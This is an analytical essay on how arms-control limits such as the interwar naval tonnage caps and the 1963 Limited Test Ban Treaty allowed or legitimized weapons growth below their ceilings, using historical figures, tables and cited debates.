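# Arms control ceilings that legitimized weapons buildup below the limit

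## How an arms limit can permit growth beneath it

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to limit their weapons. *An Introduction to Arms Control* (Larsen, 2002) defines the term broadly to include every agreement by which states regulate some part of their present or potential military strength, whether the number, type, location or readiness of their weapons. Many such agreements only set a limit, such as a number of ships, a missile range or the size of an explosion, and anything below that limit remains lawful.

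Governments, armed services and manufacturers can treat a ban on weapons above a limit as approval of weapons below it, and can cite that approval when they ask for money or answer critics. For example, SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of missile launchers on each side but did not address the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

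Herbert Scoville, who had worked on arms control inside the American government, argued in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977) that agreements had rarely limited nuclear arms and had often fed the race to build them. He was less consistent about how this happened, calling an agreement the basis for expanded programmes in one place and an excuse for them in another, and describing one ceiling as an "authorization". If an agreement was an excuse, the government had already decided to expand, whereas a basis suggests that the programme would have been smaller without the agreement. Anyone who wants to learn from the record, including those who now propose international prohibitions on AI capabilities, needs to know which explanation the evidence supports.

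### The terms

A *ceiling* is an agreed maximum number or size of a weapon or activity, and anything up to it is allowed. For example, a treaty might allow each side 100 submarines. A *threshold* is a technical value, such as a range or a payload, above which a ban or a stricter rule applies. If a treaty bans torpedoes with a range above 50 kilometres, the parties can still build as many shorter-range torpedoes as they like.

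*Headroom* is how far a party's arsenal is below the agreement's limit when it signs. A navy with 60 submarines under a ceiling of 100 has headroom of 40, while a navy with 120 has none and must scrap 20.

The *warhead* is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and its *yield* is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT equivalent. The *launcher* is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile. One launcher may hold a missile with one warhead or several, and when each warhead goes to its own target, the arrangement is called a *MIRV*, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. Warheads can therefore far outnumber launchers. In an agreement that counts only launchers, the number of warheads per missile is an *uncapped dimension*, a feature that adds to military or technical power and that the agreement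 does not limit.

*Legitimization* occurs when governments or firms use an agreement as a reason, legal warrant or political cover for what it allows. The *counterfactual* is what states would probably have built or tested without the agreement.

### What arms control was meant to do

The people who founded the field of arms control around 1960 mostly did not see fewer weapons as the purpose of a limit, so growth beneath one did not necessarily mean it had failed. In a 1960 essay that the journal *Daedalus* later reprinted, Schelling (2005), an economist and one of the founders, presented military cooperation with a potential enemy as a way to make war less likely, or less violent if it came. With Morton Halperin, he soon added a third aim, to lower the cost and risk of the arms competition itself. The strategist Herman Kahn had a similar list but, by the Stimson Center's account, ranked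 saving money lower. In practice, Larsen writes, preventing war, and surprise nuclear attack in particular, came to overshadow everything else. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*, most arms controllers sought cuts only occasionally; those who wanted to eliminate weapons spoke of disarmament, and many of them distrusted arms control.

This order of priorities is based on what strategists call crisis stability, which Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, treats as the field's central contribution. Suppose that both sides prefer peace, but whoever strikes first gains a great advantage. In a crisis, each side has reason to fear that it will be attacked if it does not attack first. The remedy is weapons that can survive a first strike, and their number matters less. Larsen accepts that states practising arms control may therefore agree to *increase*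 certain categories of weapon. Two rivals that each replaced 100 exposed missiles with 150 on submarines at sea would have more missiles but might well be safer.

By the mid-1980s Schelling thought arms control had gone wrong. Michael Krepon revisits his criticism in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), a post for the blog Arms Control Wonk. Schelling made two complaints, which are in some tension. He observed that the negotiations often appeared to be driving the arms race. He also objected to the fixation on numbers, because nobody had offered a convincing reason, apart from saving money, for preferring smaller ones. He worried about the technology that the talks had left alone, which Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) lists as warheads per target, readiness, speed of delivery and accuracy. Krepon shares much of this diagnosis but defends counting weapons. He replies that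 numbers show whether countries are standing still or moving in a dangerous direction, and that reductions help to hold together the treaty under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

Cameron points out that American administrations that signed limits also kept modernizing their nuclear forces, partly to persuade sceptics at home and partly to reassure allies that the United States could still defend them. Allies who felt reassured had less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. On this reading, some of the growth was accepted to keep the number of nuclear states down, a consideration that critics of permitted growth tend to leave out. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), likewise finds that policymakers pursued several objectives at once, whichever one scholars thought correct.

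So an agreement may let arsenals grow and still serve its main purpose. But if the permitted growth is in accuracy and speed, the features that make a first strike tempting, that growth counts against the agreement even by the founders' standard.

### Five routes to growth

A navy with 60 submarines, each carrying 8 missiles, is enough to show how growth can follow a limit. The examples are invented.

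1. Headroom: a party builds up to a ceiling that stood above its existing force. The navy's government signs a treaty that allows 100 submarines, and the admirals tell parliament that the fleet is 40 short of its entitlement.

2. An uncapped dimension: a party enlarges or improves the feature that the agreement leaves free. A treaty holds the fleet at 60, the shipyards fit each hull with 16 missiles instead of 8, and the fleet's missiles rise from 480 to 960 while the count of submarines stays put.

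3. A permitted channel: a party moves the activity to a place or method that the agreement leaves open. After a ban on torpedo tests at sea, the navy digs a test basin inland, staffs it all year round, and before long fires more torpedoes there than it ever fired in open water.

4. Concessions made at home to win approval: a government pays for votes with weapons that the agreement does not cover. Five senators agree to support the submarine treaty once the president has ordered 50 new bombers.

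5. Designing to the line: a manufacturer builds a product whose specification falls just inside a limit. Under a ban on exporting torpedoes with a range above 50 kilometres, the firm brings out a model that reaches 49.

States can shift from adding weapons to improving them without a treaty. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, distinguishes growth in the number of existing weapons from their replacement with better ones, and argues that a race tends naturally toward replacement wherever states are able to innovate. One of his cases is the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the 1850s, when no agreement capped sailing ships. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. The French concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, although Britain still led by 35 to 10 under sail. The side with fewer weapons has a motive to switch to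 a new kind with or without a treaty, so a shift from quantity to quality after a treaty is, by itself, weak evidence that the treaty caused it.

Some treaties leave room for weapons development on purpose. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences was deliberately designed to hold Soviet deployments to a level that the American Congress was willing to match, while still allowing the testing through which the United States could develop better technology. At least one party therefore meant to allow this testing, so it would be a mistake to call it a loophole.

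Concessions at home have the most explicit theory behind them. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, model the approval of a treaty as a game among a president, an expert legislator and the legislator whose vote decides. Each of them values a level of military effort *m*, given the adversary's effort *m*<sub>F</sub>, at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *m*<sub>F</sub>).

The first term is what remains for civilian consumption. The second is the share of some international prize that relative strength secures, weighted by *g*, which is high for a hawk and low for a dove. A sufficiently dovish president would like to cut military effort even if the adversary cheated, so the deciding legislator can learn little about the treaty's safety from the president's decision to propose it. The expert knows whether the adversary is likely to comply. If the expert is hawkish enough,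 an endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows that the president won it with a concession, usually extra defence effort in areas outside the treaty.

Kreps and her co-authors test the argument on two pairs of American treaties, which is a narrow base of evidence. The Republican presidents had no trouble with ratification, while the Democrats had to offer substantial concessions. Barack Obama won approval for his treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major nuclear modernization. Kreps and her co-authors conclude that increases elsewhere offset part of the cut, which is a more modest claim than Scoville's. They do not claim that total military effort ends up higher than it began.

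Arsenals can also grow before a treaty is signed. Scoville complained that officials defended weapons of doubtful military value as bargaining chips for the talks, and that nobody would give the weapons up once they existed. The negotiations themselves cause this kind of growth, which may have little to do with how high the eventual ceiling is.

### Three claims of rising strength

Critics of arms limits make at least three claims, often without separating them. The mildest is that a limit *failed to prevent* growth. Kenneth Adelman, in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, found that conservatives and liberals agreed on this, with conservatives citing the continued Soviet buildup and liberals the continued arms race. A stronger claim is that the limit *redirected* growth from what it restricted to what it did not. The strongest is that it *added* to growth, leaving the parties with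 more than they would have had without an agreement.

Comparing the number of weapons before and after a treaty isn't enough to determine whether the treaty increased the buildup, limited it, or had no effect. Suppose a hypothetical navy grows from 60 submarines to 100 in the ten years after it accepts a ceiling of 100. If it would have built up to 100 anyway, the treaty had no effect. If it would have stopped at 70, but its admirals treated the ceiling as a target, the treaty added 30 submarines. If it would have reached 130, the treaty prevented 30 submarines from being built, even though the fleet grew by two-thirds.

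The effect of redirection is harder to judge. Suppose that without a treaty the navy would have had 100 submarines with 8 missiles each, or 800 missiles. A treaty freezes the fleet at 60 submarines, and the navy spends the savings on bigger hulls. If each hull carries 12 missiles, the navy has 720, fewer than it would have had without the treaty. If each carries 16, it has 960, a net increase.

The usual defence of arms control depends on the same kind of comparison. Larsen argues that negotiation lets states be secure with fewer weapons than they would choose on their own. He and Scoville disagree about how many weapons states would have built without negotiated limits, a number nobody has observed.

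### Four questions for each case

A ceiling at or above what the parties already have cannot force cuts when they sign it, but it may still have an effect later. Scoville, a critic of easy treaties, pointed out that neither superpower had plans to station weapons of mass destruction in outer space when they agreed not to. Yet he credited the ban with ending fanciful schemes that aerospace companies had been promoting.

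An account of what happened below an arms limit has to cover more than the unit the agreement counts, or it will leave out growth in dimensions the agreement does not cap.

Useful evidence of what states would have built without the agreement mostly predates it: plans and budgets from before the talks, production lines already running, and the rate of building in the preceding years. Motives matter as well. Huntington distinguishes states that want a fixed level of arms whatever others do from states that measure themselves against a rival. States with a fixed goal will build to it under any ceiling that leaves room, while those measuring themselves against a rival may adopt the rival's allowance as their own goal. He adds that some governments expand their forces to help industry or employment, and a treaty may have little to do with that.

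Budget requests, testimony and sales material can show directly that people used an agreement to legitimize a buildup. They don't prove that the agreement caused it, because an official defending a programme will cite whatever helps. The lack of a citation doesn't rule out cause either, since an engineer can design to a threshold without ever mentioning it. A citation is the strongest evidence when it won money or permission that someone had previously refused.

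## The interwar naval treaties and the 10,000-ton cruiser

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their battleship fleets but let them build as many cruisers as they liked. Battleships carried the heaviest guns and armour. Cruisers were smaller and faster, and navies used them to protect trade routes and scout for the main fleet. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and all five navies soon began building ships of about that size.

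### What the treaty limited

The negotiators measured ships by "standard displacement", in effect a ship's weight including crew, guns, ammunition and stores but not fuel. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits each country's total tonnage of *capital ships*, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. The ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and, apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building one until November 1931. After the first round of scrapping, Britain still had 580,450 tons, which was above its ceiling, and had to reduce that total as it replaced old ships.

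The rules for cruisers were much looser. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons, and new ones could carry guns of up to 8 inches. Anything bigger counted as a capital ship. The number of cruisers was not limited, because the powers could not agree on a limit. The Americans had proposed extending the battleship ratios to cruisers, but Britain wanted 450,000 tons for itself to protect the empire's shipping, and France objected too. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios could not be applied to other kinds of ship.

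The British delegation suggested the 10,000-ton limit because it wanted to keep Britain's new Hawkins class, ships of just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. Most British cruisers built during the First World War weighed between 4,000 and 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns, so the negotiators based the limit for all cruisers on the largest ones afloat. The limit also suited the Americans, who wanted ships that could cross the Pacific, and the Japanese, who were already planning larger cruisers. Cruisers would therefore probably have grown somewhat even without a treaty.

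### Why the navies built to the limit

A navy that built 6,000-ton cruisers risked meeting 10,000-ton ones that could outrange them. The ban on new battleships gave navies a second reason to build to the limit, since a 10,000-ton cruiser was now the most powerful gun-armed warship that most signatories could start building. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the General Board, the committee of admirals that advised the American navy secretary, ranked these cruisers second only to capital ships, and the British agreed.

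In mid-1927, TIME magazine counted 14 of the new 10,000-ton cruisers for Britain, four for Japan, three for France, and two each for Italy and the United States, and blamed the Washington limit for the type's existence. Braisted gives 13 for the British Empire and eight for Japan, but his Japanese figure includes ships that were only projected. He adds that the Americans had started only two of the eight that Congress authorized in 1924. By the end of 1929, the British Empire had laid down 13 of these cruisers, the United States and Japan eight each, France six and Italy four.

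In July 1927, William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, argued against the limit. He said that by accepting it, Britain had found itself launched on a programme of powerful and expensive ships with no end in sight, because each country could have as many as it wanted. *Britain Wants Reduction in Cruiser Total*, a press cable in Papers Past, reports the speech. Bridgeman was then trying to persuade other countries to accept smaller cruisers, and he said little about who had first suggested 10,000 tons. Still, his account fits the timing of the programmes, and he was responsible for asking Parliament for the money.

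The 10,000-ton limit shaped the ships' design. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" whose designers had sacrificed protection to fit high speed and heavy guns into the permitted weight. Manufacturers later designed missiles to a limit in a similar way, keeping them just under a 300-kilometre export threshold. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, came out at about 9,100 tons, so their designers had given up armour that the treaty would have allowed.

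Other navies built cruisers over the limit. Italy's Trento class slightly exceeded 10,000 tons, and its Zara class, begun in 1929, exceeded 11,000, although Italy declared that both complied. Japan's Myōkō class was about a tenth over the limit. Cheating was easy because the treaty provided for no inspections. It required the parties to report the displacement of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of the cruisers they built for themselves.

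### The battleships that nobody built

The treaty that allowed these cruisers also stopped the construction of many capital ships. Its scrapping lists include 13 unfinished American ships, six unfinished Japanese ships, eight more that Japan had planned but not begun, and four that Britain was building or planning. The lists also include dozens of older vessels, many of which the navies would have retired soon anyway. The cancellations and scrapping saved the United States alone hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

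Some of the unfinished hulls became aircraft carriers. Each power could convert two, and the Americans converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Historians at the U.S. Navy point out that the powers had nearly used up their battleship allowances but had most of their carrier allowances left.

The evidence that Britain would have finished the rest of its planned ships is weak. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, describes a plan for eight new capital ships at a cost of £84 million. But in 1919 a cabinet committee had proposed limiting the entire annual naval budget to £60 million, and the 1921 budget contained only £2.5 million for preparatory work on four ships. Lord Lee, Bridgeman's predecessor, defended them partly as a bargaining position for future talks. Scoville later complained about bargaining chips of this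 kind, but Britain did give these up. The evidence for the United States is stronger because its ships were already being built. By Hall's figures, if every navy had completed the programmes authorized by January 1919, the American fleet would have grown from 16 capital ships to 35 in about five years.

A rough comparison suggests that the new cruisers used up only part of the savings. TIME put the price of one at about $10 million, or £2 million at the exchange rate then, so Britain's 13 would have cost some £27 million, about a third of the price of the eight capital ships. Prices had fallen since 1921, which makes the gap look larger than it was. The magazine also reported that American naval spending had stayed at about $320 million a year for five years. The treaty redirected competition into cruisers, but the navies probably spent no more in total than they would have on an open battleship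 race.

### Repairing the gap at Geneva and London

The three largest navies met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to attend. The Americans proposed limiting total cruiser tonnage to between 250,000 and 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and between 150,000 and 180,000 for Japan. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted to use its tonnage for large ships with long range. Britain had bases around the world but more shipping to protect, so it wanted at least 70 cruisers, most of them small. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, calculated that the British fleet would require 600,000 tons of cruisers, twice the upper American figure.

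Equal tonnage would not have settled the matter. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that two fleets with 100,000 tons of battleships each were about equally strong, but that nobody could say the same of ten 10,000-ton cruisers and twenty 5,000-ton ones (Hansard, 1927). The Spectator's *Naval Limitation* reported that Britain offered to cut the maximum size of later cruisers to 7,500 tons once the powers had fixed the number of 10,000-ton ships. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Saito, suggested no more than ten of the large ships each for Britain and the United States and seven for Japan, but Britain already had more than ten built or under construction.

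The Americans eventually conceded a ceiling of 400,000 tons, which the General Board itself considered close to no limit at all. Jones assumed that it would allow the Americans 25 of the large cruisers. Bridgeman refused. According to The Spectator (1928), he later explained that if he had accepted, he would have gone to a conference on limiting armaments and agreed to increase them. The conference broke up in August without a treaty.

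Congress then expanded the American programme. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, building or authorized, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. The cruisers totalled just over 300,000 tons, about what the Americans had proposed at Geneva, so the United States seems to have wanted much the same fleet with or without an agreement. The navy's standing demand for parity with Britain explains this better than the Washington limit does.

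Negotiators next tried to measure different ships in a common unit, which they called the yardstick. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the General Board said 50. The Board complained that the result depended on the values chosen. The formula never produced an agreed measure of strength, but it brought the two governments back to negotiations, and Britain reduced its demand to 50 cruisers.

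In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, the three powers finally capped their cruiser fleets. The treaty allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, the British Empire 15 and Japan 12, and set ceilings on total cruiser tonnage for the end of 1936. Hansard (1930) records the tonnage in service that month, counting only completed ships less than 20 years old.

| | In service, April 1930 (tons) | London ceiling (tons) | Headroom (tons) |
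|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 327,111 | 339,000 | 11,889 |
| United States | 90,500 | 323,500 | 233,000 |
| Japan | 166,815 | 208,850 | 42,035 |

Joseph Kenworthy, a member of Parliament and former naval officer, pointed out that all three fleets could now grow, and the American one enormously. A. V. Alexander, who had succeeded Bridgeman, called this "most unfair", because it ignored ships under construction and the programmes the navies would otherwise have completed. He cited President Hoover's claim that the treaty would save the United States £200 million in reaching parity with Britain.

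Alexander had the stronger argument. The Americans dropped five of their 23 planned 8-inch cruisers, and Britain settled for at least 20 fewer cruisers than it had demanded in 1927. Braisted judged that the treaty forced Japan to stop or drastically cut its naval construction, which gave the Americans time to catch up. Admiral William Pratt, the American navy's adviser at London, doubted that Congress would pay for enough ships by 1936 to restore the old 5:3 ratio over Japan, and he did not treat the allowances as a forecast of what would be built. The London treaty left every party room to build, but it still limited growth because they had planned to build more than it allowed.

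The 1930 London Naval Treaty also gave designers a new limit to build up to. It classed cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches as "light", so Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight, and later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones. The Americans responded with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. In 1936 the remaining negotiators agreed to reduce the maximum for new cruisers to 8,000 tons, which might save £300,000 on each large British cruiser, according to Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers*. By then Japan had walked out, and the agreement had little effect.

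### The Anglo-German agreement of 1935

After Germany's defeat in 1918, the Treaty of Versailles placed it under much tighter limits. It was allowed six armoured ships, six light cruisers and a small number of destroyers and torpedo boats, but no submarines. Replacements for the armoured ships could not exceed 10,000 tons. The Allies expected coastal defence vessels, but German designers used diesel engines and welding to build the "pocket battleships", which had 11-inch guns and enough range to raid the Atlantic. Germany declared them at 10,000 tons, but they too were heavier.

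In June 1935 Britain agreed to a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Germany could also have submarines again, at first up to 45 per cent of the British level and eventually up to the same level. Thirty-five per cent of Britain's allowance under the Washington treaty was 183,750 tons of capital ships, about three times the 60,000 tons of armoured ships that Versailles had permitted.

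Britain and Germany made the agreement by exchanging notes, without the consent of France or Italy, which had also signed the Treaty of Versailles. Britain could not repeal the treaty alone, but as one of the main powers that might have enforced its naval clauses, it clearly legitimized Germany's naval buildup by accepting, in writing, a fleet that broke them.

The British had reasons to accept a German fleet fixed at about a third the size of their own. Hitler had publicly rejected the military clauses of Versailles in March, and British officials did not expect to enforce the naval ones. Hall writes that the race with Germany before 1914 had become so expensive that Britain abandoned its rule of matching the next two largest navies combined. The fixed ratio would leave Britain ships to spare for a possible war with Japan, and officials hoped to draw Germany into wider limits on the size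 and armament of ships.

Germany probably could not have built large warships much faster without the agreement. It had begun the battleships *Gneisenau* and *Scharnhorst*, both far above the Versailles limit, in the weeks before the signing, and it launched its first new submarine three days before. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. When war began that September, four years after the signing, the German navy had those two battleships and three pocket battleships in service. Their declared total of 82,000 tons was less than half the capital-ship allowance, so the ceiling can hardly have slowed construction. There is also little sign that the agreement sped it up, though it did let Germany build in the open.

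France used the agreement as a pretext for its own programme. In 1935 it began building the battleship *Richelieu*. Together with two smaller battleships already under construction, this exceeded the 70,000 tons of new capital ships that France could build before the Washington treaty expired. When Britain objected, the French government replied that Britain had itself set aside the Versailles limits. France was also worried about new German and Italian battleships, and would probably have built the *Richelieu* without the agreement.

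## The 1963 test ban and the move of nuclear testing underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted where countries could test nuclear weapons but not how many tests they could conduct. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but kept the right to test underground. Over the next three decades, the two superpowers conducted nearly 1,200 underground tests, about twice as many as they had conducted in all environments before the treaty.

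### What the treaty banned

Public alarm about fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion scatters, pushed the governments to negotiate. In 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific released 15 megatons instead of the expected six. Its fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, and 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. The large tests of those years left traces of radioactive strontium in everyone's bones.

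The treaty text, in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It forbids underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and it sets no limit on their number, yield or purpose. In the preamble, the parties declared that they wanted to end all nuclear test explosions, including those underground, "for all time" and would go on negotiating to do so.

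### Why underground tests stayed legal

The three governments had begun talks on a complete ban in October 1958 and suspended their own tests while they negotiated. The main obstacle was detecting underground tests. Monitoring stations can identify most atmospheric tests from a distance, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

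*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the American government then mistakenly undermined this finding. New data from its own tests seemed to show that far more Soviet earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

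The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Later they considered eight to ten sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and suggested two or three again at the end of 1962. By then the two sides were only a few visits apart, but they also disagreed about how the inspections would work. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, regarded the inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

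The Americans had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere as early as 1959. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, worried that continued underground testing would give countries seeking nuclear weapons a loophole. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. When the negotiators met in Moscow that July, they still discussed a complete ban first, but gave up on it over how to monitor underground tests.

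By this time underground testing had become a workable substitute. Crews placed a device in a tunnel or at the bottom of a deep shaft, sealed it in, and could later drill back down for samples. The United States had held 22 underground tests before the moratorium that began in 1958, and another 67 in 1961 and 1962. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, Kennedy recognized that American weapons development could continue entirely underground, and the Soviets had reached the same conclusion about their own programme from their experience of just two tests.

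### Counting the tests

The total number of American tests depends on whether it includes those held jointly with Britain. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives 1,030, which the table below uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) gives 1,054 because it includes 24 joint underground tests in Nevada. The division by environment comes from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. That source lists the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with the tests, but the table omits them.

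The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, but the annual counts do not separate tests before that date from tests after it. The table therefore treats 1964 as the first year under the treaty, although some of the 43 American underground tests in 1963 took place after the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union held no tests in 1963.

| | United States, 1945–63 | United States, 1964–92 | Soviet Union, 1949–63 | Soviet Union, 1964–90 |
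|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, space and under water | 215 | 0 | 219 | 0 |
| Underground | 132 | 683 | 2 | 494 |
| Total | 347 | 683 | 221 | 494 |
| Average per year | 18.3 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 18.3 |

On these figures, the average rose by about a quarter in both countries. Including the joint tests with Britain raises the American average after 1963 only slightly, from 23.6 to 24.3.

The choice of baseline matters much more, because testing before the treaty was uneven. The moratorium lasted from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke it, and both countries then tested more often than ever before.

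| Period | United States, tests per year | Soviet Union, tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 53.0 | 69.0 |
| 1964–70 | 44.9 | 15.7 |

The treaty allowed testing to grow from nothing if the baseline is the moratorium, but testing fell if the baseline is 1961 and 1962, slightly in the United States and by more than three-quarters in the Soviet Union. The years 1951 to 1958 are a fairer baseline than either, and both countries tested more often in the first seven years of the treaty than they did in that period. But the pace had already been rising quickly before the moratorium, from 16 American tests in 1951 to 77 in 1958.

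The number of tests is also a poor guide to their explosive yield. *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper from the American environmental group NRDC, estimates that Soviet tests released about 285 megatons in total, 220 of them in 1961 and 1962. A single explosion in October 1961 released 50. After 1963 the Soviet Union released only 38 megatons in 494 tests, and the United States released about the same amount.

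### The price of Senate approval

Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and he was unlikely to get them if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed the treaty. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They also worried that a treaty would create "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard. They agreed to support it on four conditions, which they called safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reprints them. In short, they required:

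1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons;
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the plans to Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, in an open letter and a top-secret annex, *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*. In the annex, he promised a "vigorous underground test program". The administration had already asked Congress to fund a specific number of tests, now redacted, for fiscal year 1964. Gilpatric called that number "somewhat low" because the ban on atmospheric tests created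 new requirements underground. He said officials were preparing to add higher-yield tests and more elaborate tests of how explosions affect weapons and equipment. He expected the Soviet Union to accelerate its underground testing too.

Gilpatric's comparison of the new plan with the administration's earlier one is the best evidence that the treaty itself increased the demand for underground tests. He wrote in secret, before the tests took place. But he was also trying to reassure a powerful senator, which gave him a reason to promise a large programme.

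The administration also wanted to keep its options open. At a White House staff meeting on 21 August, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, argued against defining an underground test precisely, because nobody knew what testing the country would need in ten years. He said that treaties succeeded through "artful interpretation", according to one officer's record of the meeting.

In a letter on 10 September, Kennedy gave the Senate leaders of both parties "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" about the safeguards. The assurances helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, who read the letter to the Senate the next day. The CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963), a copy of part of that day's debate, shows how supporters used the promises. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told his colleagues that the government would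 maintain its superiority through "intensive underground testing programs". His committee had printed Gilpatric's open letter in its hearings. Senator Vance Hartke welcomed the president's assurance that the country would continue tests that were "legal under the treaty".

Fulbright also quoted the Soviet government, which had told Chinese critics of the treaty that the Soviet Union could still test underground and enlarge its nuclear stockpile. The US and Soviet governments were therefore both using the treaty to legitimize further testing, although its preamble committed them to seek an end to testing. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

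### What the tests made possible

The United States held 45 underground tests in 1964, 38 in 1965 and 48 in 1966. They included the kinds of tests that Gilpatric had promised. In June 1966, for example, the Pentagon measured the effects of a 62-kiloton explosion in a Nevada tunnel, and later that month the Los Alamos laboratory set off a 365-kiloton explosion at the bottom of a shaft.

The safeguard on detection also led to nuclear tests. In 1964 American scientists exploded a 5.3-kiloton device under Mississippi to study how to detect tests. Two years later they set off a much smaller one in the cavity it had left, to find out how well a large hole muffles the shock, because opponents of a complete ban had warned that the Soviet Union might hide tests this way.

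In 1971, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with making possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, both of which carried MIRVs. Without the tests, he said, the country would have had systems that "at best could be a fraction as effective" against defended targets, and an effective defence against missiles would most likely have been impossible. Walske advocated testing and had reason to exaggerate, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) reports that the State Department has also acknowledged that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development.

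The government did not maintain its readiness to resume atmospheric testing as well as it maintained its underground programme. Readiness was expensive, and the success of underground testing made it less useful. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement for prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress forbade any spending on it. By then, the underground programme had continued for almost 30 years.

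### Whether the treaty caused the growth

American testing was moving underground before the treaty. All ten American tests in 1961 were underground, and so were 57 of the 96 in 1962. The United States held its last atmospheric test in the Pacific in November 1962, nine months before the signing, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. In 1963 it and Britain jointly set off four more explosions on the surface in Nevada. The United States never exceeded its 1962 total of 57 underground tests in any later year, although it held 56 in 1968.

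The treaty therefore probably did not raise the number of American underground tests much above its previous level. Gilpatric wrote that the quality of the tests mattered more than their number. The safeguards may have added larger and more complicated tests, and made it politically harder for later presidents to cut the programme.

The treaty changed Soviet testing far more. The Soviet Union had held 219 tests above ground or under water and only two underground, and it then moved all its testing underground. From 1965, however, it also set off 124 "peaceful" explosions, mostly to create underground cavities, survey the country's geology or extract oil and gas. It used five of them to put out burning wells. Without all 124, its average after 1963 falls from 18.3 tests a year to 13.7, slightly below the average before the treaty.

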